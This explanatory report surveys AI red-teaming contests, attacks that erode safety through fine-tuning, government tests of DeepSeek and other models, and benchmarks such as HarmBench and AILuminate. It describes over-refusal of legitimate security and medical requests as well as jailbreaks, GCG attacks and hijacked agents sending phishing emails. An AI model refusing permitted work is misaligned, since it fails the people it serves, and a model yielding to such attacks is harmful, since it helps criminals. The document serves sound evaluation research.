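In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. The cause was apparently a hidden step that added words about diversity to users' requests, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't all show white men. Anyone could find the problem by prompting, but to learn why nobody had caught it before release, an investigator would have to ask how Google chose and tested the hidden step.

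Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that the public gets to test a system only after the company has decided what to build and finished building it. Prompting can still help uncover such causes if someone with access to the system follows up, as the judges did with WildGuard's setting. The public contests have mostly lacked that access.

### The case for letting the public in

Supporters of public contests point first to the range of people the contests attract. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't red-team at scale on its own and needs people with different backgrounds. One contestant in 2023, Carlos Moreno, led a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa and worried about how Oklahoma's students would learn about racism now that a state law restricts how schools teach it. He tried a test few companies would have thought of, asking a model about William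 H. Murray, an important figure in the state's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws.

Language is another reason to recruit widely. Andreas Haupt, a German-speaking contestant, found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. In a public challenge in Singapore, described by the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA (2026), testers tried to get a model to reveal a secret phrase. In one comparison, success in English took 58 techniques and just over an hour, while in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, a simple question worked on the first try.

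Contests also produce public knowledge, while companies keep most of their own red-teaming private. The organisers in 2023 made the conversations available to researchers, and AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and model response from the 2024 event.

Opening a contest to the public doesn't guarantee variety, however. Most contestants in 2024 tried to get past the filter, as hackers might be expected to. McGregor and colleagues think the judges could handle the workload partly because the contestants had such similar experience. The 2023 organisers had flown in 220 students to make the group of contestants more varied.

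### What the builders of red-teaming datasets overlook

The conversations from a contest can become a dataset for testing later models, but its usefulness for this depends on what the people preparing it keep. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, who write prompts from scratch, reuse existing collections or draw on people's conversations with models. The researchers conclude that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

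The 2024 judges found that some answers were dangerous or harmless depending on what the user wanted the information for, and that some material was taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. A dataset of isolated prompts usually leaves out this context. It also misses failures that develop over several messages. In 2023, for example, a contestant kept claiming to be a historian until a model agreed that the US constitution protects a "right to violence".

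A model can respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models assigned lower-status jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard American English. Testers could not detect this bias with a dataset written only in standard English. Most red-teaming datasets are in English and come from institutions in richer countries. The researchers recommend designing tests for particular uses, asking specialists in those fields to help define harm, and examining whole exchanges as well as single answers.

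## Does a high chat score mean a safe model? Fine-tuning tests and DeepSeek

The chat model with the best answers is not necessarily the safest, so one score may not be enough to judge both. A developer can improve a model's answers without doing anything for its safety. A model that understands requests better should also be better at spotting harmful ones, but a more capable model can also give a criminal better help.

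### Harmless training, harmful answers

One way to test whether chat scores and safety are linked is to change a model and measure both again. Companies often fine-tune chat models for specific uses such as tutoring. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this weakens a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through its online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small Meta model that anyone could download.

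Their main training set was Alpaca, about 52,000 everyday instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. The researchers removed 1,902 examples related to safety, to imitate a customer who takes no special precautions, and trained each model once on the rest. They also tried Dolly, about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. For the Llama model, they added LLaVA-Instruct, which has 80,000 examples about images.

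To measure safety, the researchers wrote or adapted 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the developers' policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Training examples | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
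| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

After training on Alpaca, the Llama model gave 53 fully harmful answers instead of one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 105 instead of 18. (The starting rates vary because each dataset has its own standing instructions to the model, which the researchers used both before and after training.)

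Longer training didn't raise the rates, perhaps because the models also became worse at answering harmful requests. After five passes through Alpaca, the rates were 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13.0% for Llama. The training settings mattered more. Llama's rate reached 46.4% when the researchers departed from Meta's recommended settings and made larger, less stable changes to the model.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. On a public set of 520 harmful requests, judged by keyword search, the Alpaca-tuned Llama model rose from 0% to only 5.2%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.8% to 20.2%. Both tests show an increase, but a developer who saw only the 5.2% might not worry much.

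Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may simply forget some of its earlier safety training, or examples that always reward helpfulness may push it towards complying with everything. Mixing in 250 examples of refusals lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 did no better, and the rate never returned to the original 5.5%.

### What happened to the chat score

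An appendix to the paper gives MT-Bench scores only for the original GPT-3.5 Turbo and three fine-tuned versions of it. Two of those versions came from deliberate attacks, and the third was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. The original scored 8.00 out of 10 and the Alpaca version 6.68. The researchers didn't score the Dolly version or any of the fine-tuned Llama models.

Chat quality and safety both fell after fine-tuning. A developer who then ran MT-Bench would have seen a lower score, but the score would not have shown that the model had become more willing to help with fraud. The developer might also have ignored the drop, which Qi and colleagues expected because Alpaca partly undid OpenAI's more careful training. They point out that companies usually fine-tune to improve a particular task and may accept a lower general score.

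Comparing the two models shows that a higher MT-Bench score doesn't guarantee a safer model. The original Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 6.27, according to the leaderboard figure quoted in the appendix. The Alpaca version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.41 points higher, yet it gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of the requests, against 0.3% for Llama. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo was also both better at chat and more often harmful than Llama. Two models can't establish a general rule, and some of Llama's advantage may be excessive caution, which a set of purely harmful requests can't detect.

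### Fine-tuning newer models

Later models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-2B, though less than training on harmful examples did. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on only 100 harmless examples, and attack success rates on the requests collected by Qi and colleagues rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only about 10% in a separate version of the model trained to answer science questions.

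Guo and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models, which process text in a series of layers. They estimated at each layer whether the model was heading towards refusing or complying. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Apparently the model still had the information that the request was harmful, but that information no longer led to a refusal. Starting the answer with a fixed, refusal-style phrase halved the success rate without retraining.

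In the researchers' measurements, refusals depended heavily on a few directions of change in the last layers, so a small update could disrupt them. Knowledge of science was less concentrated. This difference would explain how safety can collapse while most abilities survive.

Other experiments are less alarming. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that harmless fine-tuning lowers safety, but their measurements varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the set-up. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, then tested 80 combinations of models, training sets and settings, using four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and 1,840 harmful requests.

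Harmful answers usually became more common during the first one or two passes through the training examples, then less common. By the fifth pass, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, one of the smaller models was safer, and only the smallest was worse on average. The fifth pass also tended to give the best results on the task itself, so a company would probably use that version. An experiment that stops after one pass, like the main one in 2023, may therefore test a model when it is close to its least safe.

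Some of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of ability. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions began answering everything, including requests for dangerous advice, with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the Meta classifier used as the judge, labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the coherence of the answers and found that the least coherent models tended to get the worst safety scores.

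### Which safety scores rise with ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models to see whether more capable models are generally safer. They gave each model a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths. They weighted the test results to capture as much of the difference between models as a single score could, which was about 71% of the variation.

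The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
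|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers the judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins more votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups more equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists more attacks | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a model | Resists more attacks | −0.43 |
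| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Knows less that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues include MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because many researchers treat human preferences as a measure of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. But the capability tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, and by that standard MT-Bench is as much a test of general ability as they are.

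By contrast, more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and perhaps slightly worse. With only 26 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for human-written jailbreaks falls short of that, and the one for model-written jailbreaks barely passes. It is therefore fairer to say that there is no clear relationship than that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

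The paper doesn't compare MT-Bench directly with jailbreak resistance, but its figures limit how closely the two could match. If two measures have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other can be at most

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For MT-Bench (0.787) and human-written jailbreaks (−0.314), this comes to about 0.34. So even in the most favourable case, MT-Bench scores would have been a poor guide to which of these models resisted jailbreaks.

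A safety benchmark's name doesn't show whether its scores track capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that the accompanying text answers and another that it leaves open, where a biased model may answer with a stereotype. The correlation with capability was 0.77 for scores on the first set and −0.37 for scores on the second. The first set is largely a reading test, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether on purpose or not. They want the correlation with capability reported for every new safety benchmark.

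A high correlation suggests that a safety problem will shrink as models improve, so researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the problem is important. The strong negative result for weapons knowledge is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. It doesn't measure whether the model would share that knowledge, but it shows why a more capable model needs stronger safeguards just to stay as safe as a weaker one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, where they note that GPT-5 can produce harmful material that the much older GPT-2 couldn't.

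### DeepSeek and the US government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, published a comparison in which the more capable models were also much safer. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The safety gap was far larger. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. In simulated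 tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

The American models were both more capable and safer, but the developers also differ in how much they invest in safety training, so this comparison can't show whether greater capability made the models safer. The figures do show that a capability score can badly understate a difference in safety. A customer who looked only at ability would have seen DeepSeek as somewhat behind, and might have accepted that in exchange for a free model.

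DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested downloaded copies, not DeepSeek's online service. This is the right test for a company that plans to run the model itself. People who use the online service may get different results if DeepSeek adds filters there.

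The government's presentation of the evaluation invites more scepticism than the measurements do. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the tests covered only Chinese and American models, so they can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. CAISI was required by a presidential plan to evaluate Chinese models, and its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, so it has a motive to choose comparisons that favour American companies. That is a good reason for others to repeat the tests, though the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to explain by presentation.

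In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The claim may be true, but it applies to models from any country, and no ordinary test result could disprove it.

### Later Chinese models

CAISI's next evaluations showed that Chinese developers' models were improving. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, the strongest Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. In 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it as the strongest Chinese model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90% of a public set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much wider on an unpublished programming test, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so how close the two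 countries appear depends on the benchmark.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed safety results for what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software to exploit security flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

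GLM-5.2 was therefore more capable than earlier Chinese models and, in several respects, safer. This fits the idea that capability and safety can improve together when a developer works on both. But "safe" is too broad a word for the result, because the model was cautious when asked openly for help with an attack and completely permissive when given the work as a technical task.

CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with some of the surrounding filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. It switched the filters on for the safety tests, as in the public versions. The high ability and the low compliance were therefore measured in different configurations, and someone using the public version may get less help with legitimate security work than the capability scores suggest.

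Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can retrain it to stop refusing, so CAISI describes its test results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model. In the *Scientific American* article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall connects the growing popularity of such models with the limits of developer-controlled safeguards.

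Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows that a model can become more dangerous when its abilities improve but its safeguards don't. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Kimi K3 was more dangerous than GLM-5.2 here because it attempted the attack just as readily and was better able to carry it out.

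### Scale's cyber-misuse results

Scale, a private data company, has reported a similar gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale's test of six models in September 2026 with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An LLM judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

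The worst model, an open-weight one, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1% (at most 18 prompts). Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits when readers believe that models differ greatly and that measuring the differences takes expert work. Scale's test also used single prompts, while real attackers can keep a conversation going or use an agent.

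If the weakest closed model was near the 16% limit, it produced violations more than ten times as often as the best one. Frontier models are often only a few rating points apart on a chat leaderboard, so customers who compare them by chat score could easily overlook a large difference in how they handle cyberattacks.

But a model could also reach the figure of under 1% by declining to discuss computer security at all.

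### A model that refuses everything

Every safety rate in this section so far measures harmful answers to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Anthropic's evasive models of 2022 had a milder form of this problem.

To detect whether a model refuses safe requests, a benchmark has to include requests that a good model should answer. Röttger and colleagues built such a benchmark, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

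A model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts is only informative alongside its rate on the safe ones. A model that refused 90% of requests at random would refuse about 180 of the 200 unsafe prompts, which looks respectable, but also about 225 of the 250 safe ones. A good model refuses nearly all of the unsafe prompts and hardly any of the safe ones, so the difference between the two rates measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

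Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest in their fine-tuning experiments and left out the safe ones. If fine-tuning made a model refuse more of everything, their safety score would improve. Their separate measures of accuracy and coherence would reveal a model that had stopped working, but they might miss one that refused too often, because a model can do well at school maths and still refuse harmless questions about medicines.

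A model can respond safely to a dangerous request without refusing it, by explaining the risks and pointing to help without giving usable instructions. A judge that checks for refusals may count this response as a failure, while a judge that checks for harm will accept it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both kinds of judge on models fine-tuned on Alpaca and found that their verdicts differed, so the choice of judge could change the conclusion about fine-tuning's effect.

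### Where the line falls in computer security

Over-refusal is especially harmful in computer security, because defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. For example, security teams use port scanners to find the open entry points on a network so they can close them, but criminals can use the same tools to find a way in. According to Oathout and colleagues, most people who ask AI models for such help are developers, students and defenders.

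Their method therefore treats refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Testers write four requests on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and check whether the model becomes more cautious. Graders judge what the user asked for before they see the answer, because a harmless answer can make a request look innocent. They then judge how much the answer would help someone cause damage. A working scanner is a medium-level problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim.

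This is more fine-grained than XSTest's division into safe and unsafe, since it can show where a model becomes too cautious. It also depends more on judgment, because someone has to decide how risky each version is. The published rates of 44%, under 16% and under 1% count only violations, so we can't tell from them whether the two best models passed this part of the test.

Oathout and colleagues go further and argue that a frontier model "protects no one" by refusing to explain a port scanner, since attackers can turn to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for basic knowledge but less so for difficult attacks, where the best closed models still have an advantage and refusing withholds help that an attacker can't easily get elsewhere. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the most capable models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi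 K3 did so in none.

### Putting two scores side by side

How much a refusal rate matters depends on what people actually ask. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which treat every kind of request as equally common. They suggest a simple correction:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

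Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of the hateful requests in one benchmark and 84.8% of the sexual ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.14% of requests were of the first kind and 5.9% of the second. The formula gives about 7 answered requests per 100,000 for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. Two refusal rates that look fairly similar thus lead to a more than hundredfold difference in use. (The paper prints a figure of about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

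The same reasoning applies to over-refusal, where even a low error rate affects many requests because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly refuses 990 and wrongly refuses 19,980. It refuses about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one, despite its 99% safety score. XSTest alone would overestimate the refusal rate for ordinary harmless requests, because its safe prompts are deliberately tricky.

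A model that refuses everything will score poorly on a general helpfulness benchmark such as MT-Bench, but one that is too cautious only about medicine or security may still score well. The most useful test to report alongside a safety result is therefore one that uses harmless requests in the same area.

Even with both numbers, the better model may depend on its use. One model might answer 1% of harmful security questions and refuse 10% of legitimate ones, while another answers 3% and refuses 1%. A school choosing a homework assistant would probably prefer the first, and a company whose staff repair network flaws would probably prefer the second.

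## HarmBench: red-teaming turned into a benchmark

An attack success rate depends on which requests a study uses and how it judges the answers. For example, the Llama model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned looked about three times as harmful on their own requests as on AdvBench, a public list of requests. They judged the AdvBench answers by keyword search.

Research on automated attacks had this problem throughout. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) looked at ten papers and found at least nine ways of measuring success. One paper used 40 harmful requests and judged every answer by hand. Another used 390 and had a language model judge them. A third used GPT-4 as the judge but gave it only the disguised attack and the answer, not the harm the attack was meant to produce. AdvBench, which several papers shared, contained only 58 distinct requests after near-duplicates were removed.

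Few of the papers tested the same attacks, so nobody could tell which worked best. Some judges searched the answer for stock refusal phrases, and the success rate they measured could shift by up to 30% just from changing how much text the model was allowed to write.

HarmBench, released in February 2024, was meant to fix this. It has one list of harmful behaviours, one procedure and one judge, and anyone can use it to test a new attack or model.

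### Choosing the behaviours

The researchers, led by a group at the Center for AI Safety and the University of Illinois, first had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. With the summary as a guide, they wrote 510 behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. These fall into seven subject areas, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment, and into four formats:

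- 200 standard behaviours, which are short requests like those in earlier lists.
- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a passage of background text. One gives a voter's profile and asks for a personal email containing a false claim of election fraud.
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for the text of a book or song.
- 110 behaviours that come with an image.

HarmBench includes contextual behaviours because a model does little extra harm by repeating what a search engine would find. In a ten-minute test with Google, one researcher found answers to half of 20 sampled AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 contextual ones.

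Mazeika and colleagues also removed requests that many people have good reasons to make, such as requests for encryption software, which protects data but is also used in ransomware. This makes the verdicts clearer, but it means HarmBench can't measure how a model handles borderline requests, which matter most in fields like computer security.

### From a behaviour to a success rate

The test has three steps:

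1. An attack method takes a behaviour and produces test cases, which are the actual messages to send.
2. The target model answers each message. It always chooses the most probable next piece of text, so the same message gets the same answer every time, and it stops after 512 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. A classifier decides whether the answer shows the behaviour.

The paper compares 18 attack methods. The simplest sends the request unchanged. Another puts it into templates that users have shared online. Several have a language model write the messages, as DeepMind did in 2022, and some of these revise a message after seeing the target's answer. Others use an automated search that needs access to the target's weights, so they can't run directly on closed models.

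HarmBench is therefore a fixed list of goals, but not always a fixed list of prompts. Some of its attacks adapt to each model.

The classifier is a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4. It agreed with human labels on 93% of about 600 answers, compared with 88% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 70% for keyword search. The researchers also tested the judges on unusual cases, including random harmless paragraphs. Keyword search counted 72% of these paragraphs as successful attacks because they contained no refusal.

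HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it does it badly, so malware code with errors still counts. This separates a model's willingness from its ability. The exception is copyright, where software checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

The attack success rate is then a simple fraction:

attack success rate = successful test cases / all test cases

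Suppose the list has only three behaviours: a fake invoice, a bullying message and a false rumour about an election. An attack method writes five test cases for each. Four of the invoice attempts succeed, one of the bullying attempts and none of the rumour attempts, so the rates are 80%, 20% and 0%. Overall, 5 of 15 test cases succeed, which is 33%. (Some studies instead count the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once, which here would be two out of three.)

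A model that always wrote the fake invoice and refused everything else would also get 33%. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench for this in their 2026 review, because a single rate across such different subjects doesn't show which harmful requests succeeded.

### No attack broke every model

Mazeika and colleagues ran the attacks on 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. Each attack had a low success rate on at least one model. But all the models did badly against at least one attack, so a developer who tests against only one or two can easily get a flattering result.

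HarmBench found no correlation between size and resistance to attack within six families of models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. This is further reason to doubt Anthropic's 2022 finding that larger feedback-trained models are harder to attack. The differences between families were large, so the way a developer trains a model seems to matter far more than its size. The largest models did worse on copyright, probably because smaller ones couldn't recall the texts.

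The researchers also used the benchmark to develop a defence. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral while a strong automated attack, called GCG, kept updating the messages it used against the model. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant models until then. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, as one would expect if the model had partly learned to resist a particular attack.

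The hardened model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, half a point below the 6.5 of Mistral's own chat version, so a buyer who compared only these scores would have picked the less protected model. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that such training can greatly improve resistance while preserving general performance, but the hardened model's lower score leaves some doubt about the second claim. They call another model, Zephyr 7B, the natural comparison for their hardened one, but they give no MT-Bench score for it.

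### The same requests without the attacks

Running HarmBench in full requires a lot of computing. GCG takes about 20 minutes on a high-end chip to produce one test case for a small model, so producing one for each of the 400 text behaviours would take more than five days.

Many published HarmBench scores come from a much lighter test. The version in *HELM Safety* sends each request directly, with no attack around it, and uses a different judge, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues released *HELM Safety* in November 2024, combining HarmBench with four other tests, including XSTest and a set of Anthropic's 2022 attacks. They wanted developers to report the same safety tests, as developers largely do with ability tests. In an earlier count, only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks had been used to evaluate leading models.

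The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, used these HELM results from November 2025. A score of 1 is the safest possible.

| Model | HarmBench, direct requests | Average of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
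| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

All six models scored at least 0.92 on the other four tests, so the average makes Grok-4 look much closer to GPT-5 than it was on HarmBench.

The AIMS Lab now marks this version as saturated, meaning that the best models have little room to improve. GPT-5 scored 0.98, so it handled nearly all openly harmful requests safely. That score doesn't measure how GPT-5 would do against HarmBench's attacks, although both kinds of result are called HarmBench results.

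### A leaderboard of stored attacks

In the same month as HarmBench, the startup Haize Labs launched a public ranking of models. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard* (2024) argues that many automated attacks are gibberish that no user would type and a simple filter can catch. Haize Labs therefore collected prompts in ordinary language from eight existing datasets. Llama Guard and GPT-4 judged the answers, people checked the verdicts, and each model's score was the percentage of prompts it answered safely.

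GPT-4 and Claude 2 did much better than the other models. Haize Labs pointed out that nobody outside the companies could tell whether the models themselves were safer or whether filters around them were blocking the attacks. Models did worst on adult content, physical harm and harm to children, and did well on privacy and on legal, financial and medical advice.

Every model received the same prompts, which makes the ranking easy to repeat but less fair than it looks. One of the eight datasets contained only prompts that had already succeeded against Vicuna-13B. Such a set is bound to make Vicuna look weak and leaves out attacks that fail on Vicuna but would work on another model. Haize Labs itself hoped to replace the fixed prompts with models that adapt their attacks to the target.

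### AILuminate and its grades

AILuminate is closer to an industry standard. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit best known for benchmarks of computing speed, whose members include many large technology companies. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) dates the first full version to 4 December 2024.

AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. According to MLCommons, each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Every prompt is a single message. A group of classifiers and language models judges the answers, so no developer's own model decides alone.

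The grade depends on how a system compares with a reference. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define the reference by taking the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and using the worse of their two scores. The grading works like this, with the actual boundaries from a later draft test of jailbreaks, as given in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*:

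| Grade | Unsafe answers compared with the reference | Boundaries in the jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison: at most 0.1% of answers | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Half as many or fewer | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 46.3% or more |

These boundaries imply that the reference gave unsafe answers to about 15% of prompts, so a system could fail on more than one prompt in five and still get a "Good". The grade means "about as safe as a good small open model", but a buyer could easily think it means more. The reference will also change as small models improve, so "Good" may not mean the same level of safety from year to year.

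The judges are another source of error. Ghosh and colleagues set them up to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. Because the reference has the same bias, the grades are more reliable than the raw percentages, but a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade.

The jailbreak test measures how much safety a system loses under attack. It first sends ordinary AILuminate prompts, then applies a standard set of attacks and compares the results using the same judge. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.8 percentage points. Under attack, thirty-five got a lower grade, five of them dropping from Good to Poor, and none got better than Good. MLCommons didn't name the models, so readers can't use the results to choose between them.

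MLCommons planned to release a full version of the jailbreak test, with a public leaderboard, in the first quarter of 2026, but its website still described the test as a draft in June. The wider programme has grown. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 109 models tested, nearly 60,000 prompts, safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and a standard for agents in preparation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey of the field, relies on AILuminate for its conclusion that models do well on safety tests in normal use but less well under deliberate attack.

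### What a fixed test gains and loses

A fixed test is much cheaper than fresh red-teaming. Anthropic's manual attacks cost more than $15 each in 2022. At that rate, 12,000 new attacks, as many as AILuminate has private prompts, would cost at least $180,000 for each version of a model. A fixed test also makes comparisons fairer. HarmBench's finding about model size depended on this, because no single red team could have attacked 33 models equally hard.

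However, the test gets easier with time because all of HarmBench's attack methods date from early 2024 or before, and developers have had years to train against them. According to a forum post, *Expanding HarmBench* (2025), HarmBench's makers don't plan a successor.

HarmBench's requests are also public. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 410 of the 510 behaviours for testing and forbid anyone to tune a model on them, but they cannot enforce this. The requests could also enter a model's training data by accident, along with other internet text. A model that had learned to refuse these particular requests would score very well but might still comply with similar ones.

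AILuminate has stronger protection. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the exact make-up of its judges secret, since a developer with a copy of the judges could use them as a filter and get a perfect score. Developers who train their models to refuse everything on the tested topics risk being excluded, and other breaches can lead to a permanent ban. Even so, testing a closed model means sending the secret prompts to its developer's servers, which Ghosh and colleagues list among the ways the benchmark could fail.

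Keeping test items secret doesn't help a benchmark detect harms it doesn't cover. HarmBench has no category for models that flatter users or agents that make unwanted purchases, and the first version of AILuminate leaves out bias.

A fixed test also does not show what a determined attacker could do. Human testers working over several turns have succeeded far more often than automated attacks on the same behaviours. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get unsafe answers substantially more often than AILuminate measures. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, argues that HarmBench and AILuminate understate the risk from repeated attempts because they test single messages.

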